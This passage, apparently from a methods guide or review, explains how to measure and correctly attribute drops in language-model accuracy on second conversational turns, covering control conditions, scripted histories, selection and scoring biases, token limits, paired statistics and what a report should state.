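Ming Li and colleagues trained their models only on math and code, then tested them on database queries and tool calls. Accuracy improved on these tasks too, which is evidence that the training transfers to new subjects. But the test conversations still gave the facts one piece at a time, so the results don't show whether the training also helps in other kinds of conversation.

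### Inferring a cause from a remedy

Training can reduce the drop in accuracy, but it may do so without reversing the cause. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K conversations with its earlier replies deleted, its final-answer accuracy rose from 60.2% to 78.0%. The model could therefore already solve many of these problems from the user's messages alone. Under similar direct scoring, the trained model reached 79.9% with its earlier replies kept. Training may mainly have taught it to discount its earlier replies or to write less misleading ones.

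The drop could come from a general tendency to continue text as it began, or from chat training that discourages evasive replies. In either case, training on conversations would help even if training on single math questions had not contributed to the drop.

The methods in the table also train only on conversations that are each about a single problem, in which the user adds, clarifies or changes facts. Their success doesn't show that similar training would help when the user asks a new, unrelated problem, where the model has no further facts to wait for and no old answer to revise.

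A more direct test would train two copies of one model on the same problems for the same number of steps. One copy would get each problem in a single message, and the other would get it in a conversation. The researchers would measure *S* and *M* at regular intervals, using second turns of all four kinds. If the gap grew steadily in the copy trained on single messages, that would be good evidence that such training causes the drop. SCoRe's comparison is the closest to this test, and the gap shrank in that comparison.

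## Choosing what to compare the second turn with

The quickest way to measure a second-turn drop is to subtract the average score on second questions from the average score on first questions. If the questions differ, the result mixes the effect of the conversation with the difficulty of the questions. A model that scores 90% on one-step problems in the first turn and 78% on three-step problems in the second might also score 78% on the three-step problems if they were asked in the first turn.

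Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison in *MT-Bench-101*, a benchmark of 1,388 conversations covering 13 kinds of task. In one task, the user suddenly changes the subject. Average scores on that task fell from the first turn to the second. The researchers attribute the drop to interference from the earlier topic, and they may be right. But the two turns contain different questions, and the comparison doesn't include scores for the second questions asked alone.

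A better test keeps the final question the same, word for word, and changes only what comes before it.

### Five conditions for one question

Suppose the final question is the train problem, and the user has already asked about the baker's rolls. The scores in this table are invented to show how to read such a test.

| Condition | What the model reads before the train problem | Invented score (%) |
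|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | 90 |
| One message | The baker problem and the model's solution to it, pasted into the same user message | 88 |
| Neutral exchange | A message and reply of equal length with no problem in them | 84 |
| Own reply | The baker problem, then the model's own solution as a normal reply | 78 |
| User's messages only | The baker problem, with a short placeholder instead of the reply | 87 |

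Everything else should stay fixed, including the system prompt, the sampling settings and the limit on reply length. Commercial services can add differences that the tester doesn't see. Şenol therefore put the whole conversation into each request and turned off the service's memory, retrieval and prompt rewriting, any of which could carry information from one condition to another.

The drop from the question alone to the normal conversation is 12 points. Each of the other three conditions splits it differently.

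| Difference | Points | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone − one message | 2 | Extra text without a break between turns | Length, subject, and having to pick out the right problem |
| One message − own reply | 10 | The same text arranged as a conversation | The turn markers, and the solution's status as the model's own words |
| Alone − neutral exchange | 6 | Any earlier exchange of this length | Length, turn markers and whatever the filler contains |
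| Neutral exchange − own reply | 6 | The content of the exchange | The earlier problem, the style of the solution and any mistakes in it |
| Alone − user's messages only | 3 | The earlier question | The placeholder, and a problem that now looks unanswered |
| User's messages only − own reply | 9 | Keeping the reply | The reply's content, its length and the distance between the user's messages |

The 12 points can be divided into 2 + 10, 6 + 6 or 3 + 9. Adding the 2 points for extra text, the 6 for a neutral exchange and the 9 for keeping the reply gives 17, which is too high because the three overlap. For instance, the length of the reply contributes to all of them.

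In this invented case, the extra text lowers accuracy only a little in a single message, so length alone is an unlikely cause. Half of the drop appears after any exchange, even one without a math problem. Most of the drop disappears when the tester removes the model's reply. That would fit a model that works less carefully once the conversation contains a finished reply, but the 9 points don't separate the effect of the reply's content from the effect of its length.

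A longer placeholder can help separate the effect of an earlier reply's length from that of its content. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Jinnan Li, Jinzhe Li and colleagues (2026) replaced models' earlier replies in sharded conversations with either the single word "Acknowledged" or that word repeated to match the original reply's length. Across 264 conversations on math and five other kinds of task, the short placeholder raised scores by 6.9 points and the long one by 6.8. This suggests that length contributed little, although the researchers matched the number of words, not tokens, and a long run of one repeated word is unusual input for a model.

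Replacing a reply with a placeholder can also lower a model's score. Across all 2,973 conversations that Jinnan Li and colleagues tested with the short version, the average gain was only 2.7 points, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points. Some of the deleted replies probably contained useful work. A model might also copy the placeholder's style and give a very short answer.

An exchange meant to be neutral can also affect the model. In *AMEL* (2026), 50 turns of filler containing neutral evaluations shifted Llama 3.2 3B's judgments of code by 0.45 on the paper's bias score, and 50 turns of filler that evaluated nothing shifted them by 0.18. The clarifying questions in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* also draw attention to one of the numbers in the problem. Using two or three kinds of filler would show whether the result depends on which kind is used.

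### The same controls for other second turns

When a follow-up question depends on the first turn, the version asked on its own has to include the 26 rolls. Deleting the model's reply no longer isolates the harm the reply does, because the model may make a new mistake when it recounts the rolls.

When a fact comes late, the joined pieces serve as the one-message condition. For the neutral version, the tester can answer each fact with a fixed "Noted." *BayesBench* (2026) uses this method to track how a model's judgment of a personal dispute changes as facts arrive, and compares it with a live conversation. In both versions, the researchers add the test question after each fact to measure the judgment, then remove it from the history so that it doesn't affect later turns.

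"Are you sure?" means nothing without an earlier answer, so the control has to start after the first answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven leading models by fixing one answer in the conversation and replaying the conversation with and without a line of pushback. The version without pushback shows how often the model would have changed its answer anyway. The models' ranking when the user stated an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user only challenged the answer, so testing one kind of pushback can't replace testing the other.

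### Rotating problems through positions

A tester who wants to measure several turns at once can rotate the problems through the positions. If every problem appears equally often in each turn, the average scores for the turns cover the same problems, and differences in difficulty cancel out. Four problems, A to D, need four conversations:

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
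| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In the table, each problem comes directly after each of the others exactly once. Shifting the order by one each time (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) would be simpler, but then B would come directly after A whenever it wasn't first. If A's solution were especially confusing, it would directly affect only B, and we couldn't tell whether B was sensitive to history or A was harmful.

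Jipei He and colleagues used one fixed schedule for all models, so each problem in the second turn always followed the same first-turn problem. The four sampled runs varied the model's reply to the first problem but not the problem itself. With only 30 AIME problems, a few unlucky pairings could shift the score, and using several schedules would average out their effect.

When the same researchers analyzed the models' internal states, they could pair every problem in a group of 128 with each of 32 histories because the models only had to read the text. Generating answers for thousands of pairings takes far more compute if a model writes 50,000 tokens per answer.

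Rotation doesn't separate the effect of the turn number from the effect of the amount of history. By the fourth turn, the context contains three earlier exchanges, so it is longer than at the second turn and more likely to include a bad reply. Comparing the fourth turn with a second turn that follows one very long exchange would help to separate the effect of the number of turns from that of length.

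### The model's own replies or scripted ones

The tester also has to decide who writes the first reply. If the model writes it, the conversation resembles real use, but different models then answer the second question after different first replies.

Suppose two models each lose 20 points of second-turn accuracy after a wrong first answer and nothing after a right one. The first model gets 95% of first questions right, and the second gets 60%. In the second turn, the first model loses 1 point on average (5% of 20) and the second loses 8 (40% of 20). Both models react to a wrong answer in the same way, and the second loses more only because it gives more wrong first answers, so the gap doesn't show that it handles conversation worse. If the tester gave both models the same scripted first answers, half of them wrong, each would lose 10 points.

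Scripted replies make comparisons between models fairer, but a model can learn from them. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write the conversations in their benchmark, and five annotators had to approve each one. The tested models saw the scripted replies as their history and wrote only the newest reply, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. On several tasks, average scores rose as the conversation went on. Bai and colleagues call the improvement illusory because the scripted replies showed the models what a good answer looked like.

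To check this, they ran ChatGLM3-6B, a small chat model, on two tasks with either the reference replies or its own replies in the conversation history. Its scores rose over the turns with the reference replies and fell with its own. In one task, the first message gives an instruction and later messages supply the text to apply it to, so one good reply shows the model exactly what format to use.

Bai and colleagues think the models benefited in the same way on math, by copying the step-by-step layout of the reference solutions. This is plausible, but the comparison with ChatGLM3-6B didn't include math, and the questions changed from turn to turn. Even with the reference histories, math was the hardest of the 13 tasks, with an average score of 3.61 out of 10. GPT-4, the best model, scored 7.15. Each conversation's score was its lowest turn score, which limits the benefit of copying a pattern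 but also tends to lower the scores of longer conversations.

*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the quality of scripted replies matters. In its benchmark, a model answers the same open-ended request both on its own and after up to seven related exchanges, and another model judges which answer is better. A score below 50% means the model does worse in conversation. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%. Replacing the scripted replies, which came from GPT-4, with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the scores of six versions of Olmo 3 7B by 2 points or less.

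The quality of the scripted replies may matter more in math, where a weak reply is often wrong rather than just less helpful. A tester could check this by running two models, each once with its own first replies and once with the other's. If both models do worse after the same model's replies, the replies are the cause. If one model does worse than the other regardless of who wrote the replies, that model is more sensitive to the conversation history.

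### Keeping only conversations with a right first answer

Testers often keep only the problems that the model solved the first time, either to keep earlier errors from carrying over or to count how many right answers the model loses. Some of those answers were lucky, so accuracy on the same problems will be lower the next time even if nothing else changes.

Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 problems and has an even chance of solving each of the other 50. On the first attempt, it solves about 75, including about 25 of the uncertain ones. If it tries those 75 again in fresh conversations, it solves the same 50 and about half of the 25, or about 62.5 in total. Its accuracy on those 75 problems falls from 100% to about 83.3%, even though none of them was asked in a second turn.

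If *xᵢ* is the model's chance of solving problem *i*, its expected accuracy on a repeat attempt at the problems it solved the first time is the average of *xᵢ*² divided by the average of *xᵢ*. This equals 100% only if the model always solves every problem it can solve at all.

Suppose the model scores 80% on the kept problems in the second turn. The right baseline is a fresh attempt at the same problems, which gives a loss of 3.3 points. Using the first answers instead would show a loss of 20 points, and using the model's 75% on all 100 problems would show a gain of 5. The tester therefore needs at least two independent answers to each problem alone, one to choose the problems and one for the baseline.

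This bias can be very large on hard problems. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes a set of problems that three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, had all solved. When Haiku tried them again, it got 59% of the AIME problems wrong, and 83% of those from HLE, a very difficult general exam. A researcher who had instead asked Haiku "Are you sure?" about its original answers could easily have blamed the question for these errors.

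The opposite happens to problems that the model got wrong at first. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared accuracy on the same items within two pairs of models. Accuracy mostly fell on items where it started high and mostly rose on items where it started low. Starting accuracy wasn't the only cause of change, because the subjects that got worse differed between the two pairs.

Experiments that repair failed conversations have the same problem. Jinnan Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when given the complete task. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged." and let the model continue. In 48.4% of the 157 conversations scored as right or wrong, at least one replacement turned failure into success.

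Some of these successes may be due to chance, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation. If rerunning a failed conversation unchanged succeeded 10% of the time, six independent reruns would include at least one success in 47% of cases. The models' answers varied between runs even at temperature zero. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements that had changed scores most, only 72% gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

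They also included a proper control for one model, Qwen3-14B. In 40 conversations, they compared each replacement with a new run from the same point that kept the original reply. The replacements still raised scores by 8.5 points on average, so their effect was not just luck. Of the 219 replacements, 57 helped, 35 did harm and 127 made no difference.

### Simulated users who leak or distort facts

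A simulated user makes the conversation more natural but adds a source of error. If the model asks how many rolls each tray holds, the simulated user might reply "8, so 96 in total", which does part of the calculation and makes the task easier. Or it might mistakenly say that there are 8 trays, which makes the reference answer wrong for that conversation.

In the math conversations of Laban and colleagues, the simulated user made errors in about 7% of its turns. If the errors were independent, about 29% of conversations with five user turns would contain at least one. Most were probably harmless, but errors that change the answer lower only the multi-turn score, so they can be mistaken for an effect of the conversation itself.

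Splitting a problem can change its meaning even before a simulated user is involved. Şenol checked the 103 sharded math problems before his experiment and excluded 17 that either duplicated his earlier material or seemed to change meaning when split. For example, "half of them" is clear in a complete problem but can refer to the wrong group when another message separates it from the right one.

A tester can control for these errors by joining the messages the simulated user sent into one message and giving it to the model in a fresh conversation. If the user said "8 trays", the joined message contains the same mistake, so the mistake lowers both scores. Laban and colleagues instead joined the prepared pieces of each problem, which controls for errors in splitting the problem but not for errors the simulated user introduced later by rewording the pieces.

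The tester can also avoid using a live user. Şenol revealed the pieces in a fixed order, and Jinnan Li and colleagues replayed recorded messages, so every condition contained the same user text. But a recorded message may answer a question that the model didn't ask this time. A model also gains nothing by asking a useful question, since it gets the same facts either way. Fixed messages are therefore better for finding the cause of a drop, and a live user is better for estimating how well a model will do in practice.

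### Pairing long conversations with single messages

The train problem comes after one exchange, but the same approach can test much longer conversations. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) paired single messages with long conversations on three non-mathematical tasks that have clear right answers. Nine models completed about 100 pairs for each task.

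| Task | Single message (%) | Long conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an answer to five sentences | 76.4 | 39.6 |
| Choose the right software tool | 99.9 | 76.3 |
| Extract the details of a restaurant booking | 98.1 | 92.4 |

The drops are large, but the conversation may not have caused all of them. GPT-5 wrote the two versions from separate instructions, so the final requests may differ. For the tool task, GPT-5 was told to write single messages with a request that clearly needed one tool, but conversations with messages that were "sometimes misleading". The booking conversations could include changes of mind and other people's reservations, which would make a single message harder too.

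The five-sentence task has a different weakness, which is that the limit comes directly before the question in the single message but several turns earlier in the conversation. The drop therefore combines the effect of the intervening topics with the effect of distance from the instruction. Repeating the limit in the final message would separate the two effects. The models broke the limit more often in the conversation than in the single message, even though the scripted replies all kept to five sentences and so gave them several examples of the right behaviour.

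In a math version, the tester would give the model each final problem in exactly the same words, both alone and at the end of the conversation. The tester should also vary the number of topics separately from the number of turns, because a test that changed only the length could miss an effect of the number of topics. In Myung's tool task, accuracy fell from 98% when the conversation involved two tools to 64% when it involved five, but it did not decline steadily between 6 and 15 turns.

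## Scoring faults and statistical error

Asking the train problem in the same words, both alone and after the baker problem, makes the comparison fair. The measured drop can still be wrong, because the program that looks for the answer in each reply may pick out the wrong one, and the model may answer differently each time it is asked.

A scoring fault does little harm if it affects both conditions equally. *Checking the Checkers* (Savyasachi Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic graders, reports that rule-based math scorers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one in an unexpected format. One such scorer rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500. At that rate in both conditions, true scores of 90% and 85% would be measured as 80.6% and 76.2%, so a 5-point drop would look like 4.5 points. But if the scorer rejected 5% of right answers when the question comes alone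 and 10% in the second turn, a model that is right 90% of the time in both would seem to fall from 85.5% to 81%.

### Finding the answer in the reply

After the baker problem, a model might answer the train problem with "The average speed is 60 km/h. As before, 26 rolls are left." A scorer that takes the last number reads 26 and marks the reply wrong. Taking the first number instead would fail on "26 rolls at $2 each bring in $52," because the scorer would read 26 when the answer is 52.

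To find such errors, a tester can compare each second answer marked wrong with the answer to the first problem. Some will match by chance, especially in grade-school problems where the answers are small numbers, so the tester should also count matches with first answers from other conversations. If matches are clearly more common within the same conversation, some of the wrong answers are coming from the earlier problem. Reading the matching replies shows whether the scorer or the model mixed up the two problems.

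*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that its parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of 500 replies checked by hand. Replies with several contradictory answers caused 47% of the failures, although a 1.3% failure rate means that only six or seven replies failed. The researchers left unreadable replies out of their accuracy figures, whereas Jipei He and colleagues counted them as wrong. If unreadable replies are more common in the second turn, leaving them out can hide a drop in accuracy, and counting them as wrong can create one, so it helps to calculate the score both ways.

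When asked "Are you sure?", a model that correctly answered 26 may reply "Yes, that's still correct" without repeating the number. A scorer that finds no number in the reply will count the right answer as lost, even though the model kept it. If the scorer counts 12 of 90 right answers as lost, and 8 of those 12 replies only confirm the first answer, the true loss is 4.

The simplest remedy is to require every reply in both conditions to end with a line stating the answer. Şenol required such a line, and the losses for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B remained when he excluded tasks whose final reply broke the format. If the conversations are already recorded, the tester can score them twice, counting bare confirmations once as wrong and once as repeats of the first answer.

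The opposite error makes reconsideration look helpful. If the parser can't read a correct first answer but can read the same answer when the model repeats it more plainly, the score rises even though the answer hasn't changed. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes how to detect this fault by checking whether asking again turns unreadable answers into readable ones.

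### Replies cut off by a token limit

A token limit can affect far more answers than a parsing error. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, Min Huang and Mingyan Liu (2026) used 800 math problems that Qwen3.5-4B had attempted with its hidden reasoning turned off and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The parser found no final answer in 201 of these first attempts. Three stated an answer in notation the parser didn't support, and the other 198, about a quarter of all first attempts, had hit the token limit.

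They then asked for the answers to those 198 problems again, in fresh conversations with replies limited to 32 tokens. The model got 18 right (9%) when given only the question and 67 (34%) when also given its unfinished draft. In a test of reconsideration, those 67 answers would raise the score on the 800 problems by 8.4 points, and the tester might conclude that the model had found its mistakes, even though it had never given a first answer to those problems.

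A limit on reply length can also hide a drop in second-turn accuracy if second-turn replies are shorter, as may have happened on GPQA-Diamond. If the limit cuts off 25% of replies when the question is asked alone and 15% in the second turn, the extra finished replies could raise the second-turn score by up to 10 points and cancel a real loss.

The tester should record why each reply stopped, compare the share of cut-off replies in the two conditions, and rerun both with a higher token limit. If the drop in accuracy changes, the limit caused part of it. The share of cut-off replies can differ a lot even between similar tests. In *DoubtLess* (2026), 13% of runs on AIME 2025 reached a limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 3% on AIME 2024 and none on AMC 2023.

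Discarding the cut-off replies doesn't solve the problem, because it mostly removes hard questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that replies close to a limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. Even among replies the model had finished, longer ones were wrong more often.

### Chat templates and earlier reasoning

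Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that leaving out the chat template lowered scores, especially for models trained to follow instructions. In a second-turn test, the formatting may be wrong in only one condition, since a script might apply the template correctly to a single message but paste the history in as plain text.

To check this, the tester can decode the exact token sequence the model received and compare it with the template's own output. The tester can also send single questions through the multi-turn code with an empty history, which should give the ordinary single-turn score apart from chance variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model to make sure the method doesn't report a difference where there is none.

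Both conditions should also run on the same hardware and software. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME scores varied by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another.

Some models keep earlier reasoning in the history and others drop it, so two models can receive different histories even when their conversations look the same. A new model version may change this default. A script that saves the model's raw output may put back reasoning that the template is supposed to remove.

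The tester can catch this by logging the length of each earlier reply in the form the model receives it and counting empty replies. If the reasoning stays in the earlier replies, it may also use up the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. Three solutions of 40,000 tokens each would leave about 11,000 tokens of a 131,072-token window for the fourth.

Some systems shorten earlier replies to save space, and cutting off the end of a reply may remove its most useful part. Min Huang and Mingyan Liu tested the effect of keeping different parts of a draft on the same 198 problems, this time giving the model four possible answers to each. The model got 59.6% right with the full draft, 58.6% with roughly the second half, 48.5% with roughly the first half and 46.5% with no draft.

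### Counting changed answers

Once the scoring is sound, the next step is to estimate how much of the drop could be chance. Suppose a model answers 500 problems alone and again in the second turn, with these results:

| | Right in second turn | Wrong in second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 410 | 40 |
| Wrong alone | 15 | 35 |

Accuracy falls from 90% (450 right) to 85% (425 right). As in Şenol's paired test, only the changed results count, here 40 losses and 15 repairs. McNemar's test measures how far that split is from even:

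*z* = (40 − 15)/√(40 + 15) ≈ 3.4.

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more conservative version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference and gives a *z* of 3.2 here.

Treating 90% and 85% as scores from two independent sets of 500 problems gives a standard error of

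√(0.9 × 0.1/500 + 0.85 × 0.15/500) ≈ 2.1 points,

and a *z* of only about 2.4. That calculation includes the chance that one set had harder problems, which can't happen when both sets are the same. With pairing, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from 2.1 to 7.9 points instead of from 0.9 to 9.1.

The two scores alone don't determine the result of the paired test. A fall from 90% to 85% could come from 25 losses and no repairs (*z* = 5) or from 75 losses and 50 repairs (*z* = 2.2). Readers therefore can't do the test themselves if a paper gives only the two percentages.

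The number of changed answers also determines how many problems a test needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for sample size. For one answer per problem in each condition, it reduces to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² (*d* − *δ*²)/*δ*²,

where *δ* is the drop and *d* is the share of problems whose result changes. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If 11% of results change, as in the example, a 5-point drop takes about 340 problems, a 3-point drop about 950 and a 2-point drop about 2,150. MATH-500 is large enough for the first, and the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K are enough for the second but not the third. On AIME's 30 problems, even if 30% of results change, the drop has to be about 25 points.

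### Several answers to each problem

Researchers often sample each AIME problem four times, which gives 120 answers. These are not 120 independent observations, because a model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again. Let *p* be the accuracy, *n* the number of problems, *K* the number of answers to each, and *ρ* the correlation between two answers to the same problem. The standard error is

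√{*p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]/(*nK*)}.

At 60% accuracy, this is 4.5 points if the four answers are independent (*ρ* = 0) and 8.9 points if they are always all right or all wrong (*ρ* = 1), in which case the extra samples add no information. The true value usually lies in between, and *ρ* = 0.5 gives 7.1 points.

A simple way to handle this is to average the scores for each problem first. To measure a second-turn drop, the tester subtracts each problem's second-turn average from its average when asked alone, then calculates the standard error from the 30 differences.

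Sampling more answers per problem still reduces the statistical error, but only up to a point. In an example from Miller, the chance of solving a problem is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. Sampling four answers per problem then halves the variance of the average score compared with one, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. With 30 problems, the standard error falls from 9.1 points with one answer each to 6.5 with four, and it can't go below 5.3. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of problems, so only adding more problems can reduce it.

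Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute. It may only make a model always solve the problems it usually solved and always miss the others, which leaves its performance on new problems just as uncertain. Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose.

Pairing and repeated sampling together make smaller differences detectable. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated the smallest significant difference between two typical models on a coding test of 164 problems. It was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Wang expects a greater improvement when the things compared are very similar, which should often be true of one model in two conditions.

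The noise is easy to see on AIME, where GPT-4o-mini solved 4, 3 and 4 of the 30 problems in three runs with the same prompt and token limit (*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, 2026). Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs, but independent answers to 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and their own AIME results give at most 8.9. The larger figures are probably the gap between the best and worst runs.

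### Resampling problems and conversations

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a separate formula for each design. The tester draws 500 problems at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each drawn problem from both conditions, and recalculates the drop in accuracy. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual answers instead would treat answers to the same problem as independent and make the interval too narrow.

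Answers from the same conversation can also be related. In a four-turn conversation, a bad first reply can lower accuracy in the next three. Jipei He and colleagues allowed for grouping by both problem and conversation. In each of 4,000 rounds, they gave every problem and every conversation a random weight, multiplied the two weights that applied to each answer, and recalculated the difference between conditions.

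Treating several answers to the same problem as independent can change the conclusion. In the fourth turn on MATH-500, Qwen3-4B Instruct had 60 losses and 35 repairs among 2,000 pairs of answers, a net loss of 1.25 points. McNemar's test gives a *z* of 2.6 if the pairs are treated as independent, but they come from only 500 problems. The researchers published a grouped interval for a similar comparison, in which the same model used STAIR in the fourth turn and scored 1.05 points below the no-history baseline. The interval ran from a loss of 2.90 points to a gain of 0.77. An interval of the same width around the 1.25-point loss would also include zero.

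Ignoring such groups is a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error were twice the reported one, a *z* of 3.4 would fall to 1.7, which is not significant.

### Many comparisons and plans made in advance

If a tester checks eight models for a loss of accuracy and none of them really has one, there is still a 34% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction accounts for this. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the correction raises it to match.

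For example, in Şenol's tests of three models, the unadjusted p-values for removing the earlier replies were 0.0013 for Mistral-7B, 0.013 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.125 for Llama-4 Scout. Multiplying them by 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.004, 0.026 and 0.125, so the first two results remain significant.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can also make a statistically significant result non-significant. Min Huang and Mingyan Liu first compared parts of drafts on 60 of their problems, then added the other 138. On the added problems alone, the end of a draft beat the beginning with a p-value of 0.035, which rose to 0.14 after correction for six comparisons.

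The same problem arises when a tester tries several turns, benchmarks or wordings of "Are you sure?" and reports the largest drop. Jipei He and colleagues published 192 intervals for their three main models and described them as exploratory. Even if none of the differences were real, we would expect about ten of those intervals to exclude zero.

Scoring choices can also introduce bias, because a tester who has seen the results may prefer the rule that makes the drop larger. A plan written before the data arrive should name the main comparison, the scorer, how unreadable and cut-off replies will be treated, and the statistical test. Şenol had such a plan for his sharded problems. In his 100-turn experiment, he fixed the analysis after 25,039 of the 54,000 model calls but before calculating any results, and he labelled later analyses as exploratory or post hoc.

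If the scorer has to change during a test, the tester should score every reply with the final version. Min Huang and Mingyan Liu extended their parser during the main run to read ratios and large numbers with separators. They later rescored all 804 outputs and found no differences from the stored results.

The plan should also define what would count as no drop. A non-significant result isn't enough, since a small test can fail to detect a large drop. The tester could decide beforehand that a change of less than 2 points either way is negligible, and then claim no meaningful drop only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within those limits.

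### What to report

A report of a second-turn drop should state:

- the exact second message and what the model received as history, including any earlier reasoning and the number of empty replies
- the model version, chat template, sampling settings and token limit
- accuracy in both conditions on the same problems, with the numbers of losses and repairs
- the numbers of problems, conversations and answers per problem
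- the share of cut-off and unreadable replies in each condition, and how the scorer treated them
- a 95% interval for the drop, and whether it allows for repeated problems and shared conversations
- every comparison the researchers made, and which ones they had planned
- where to find the result for each problem, so that others can repeat the analysis without running the model again
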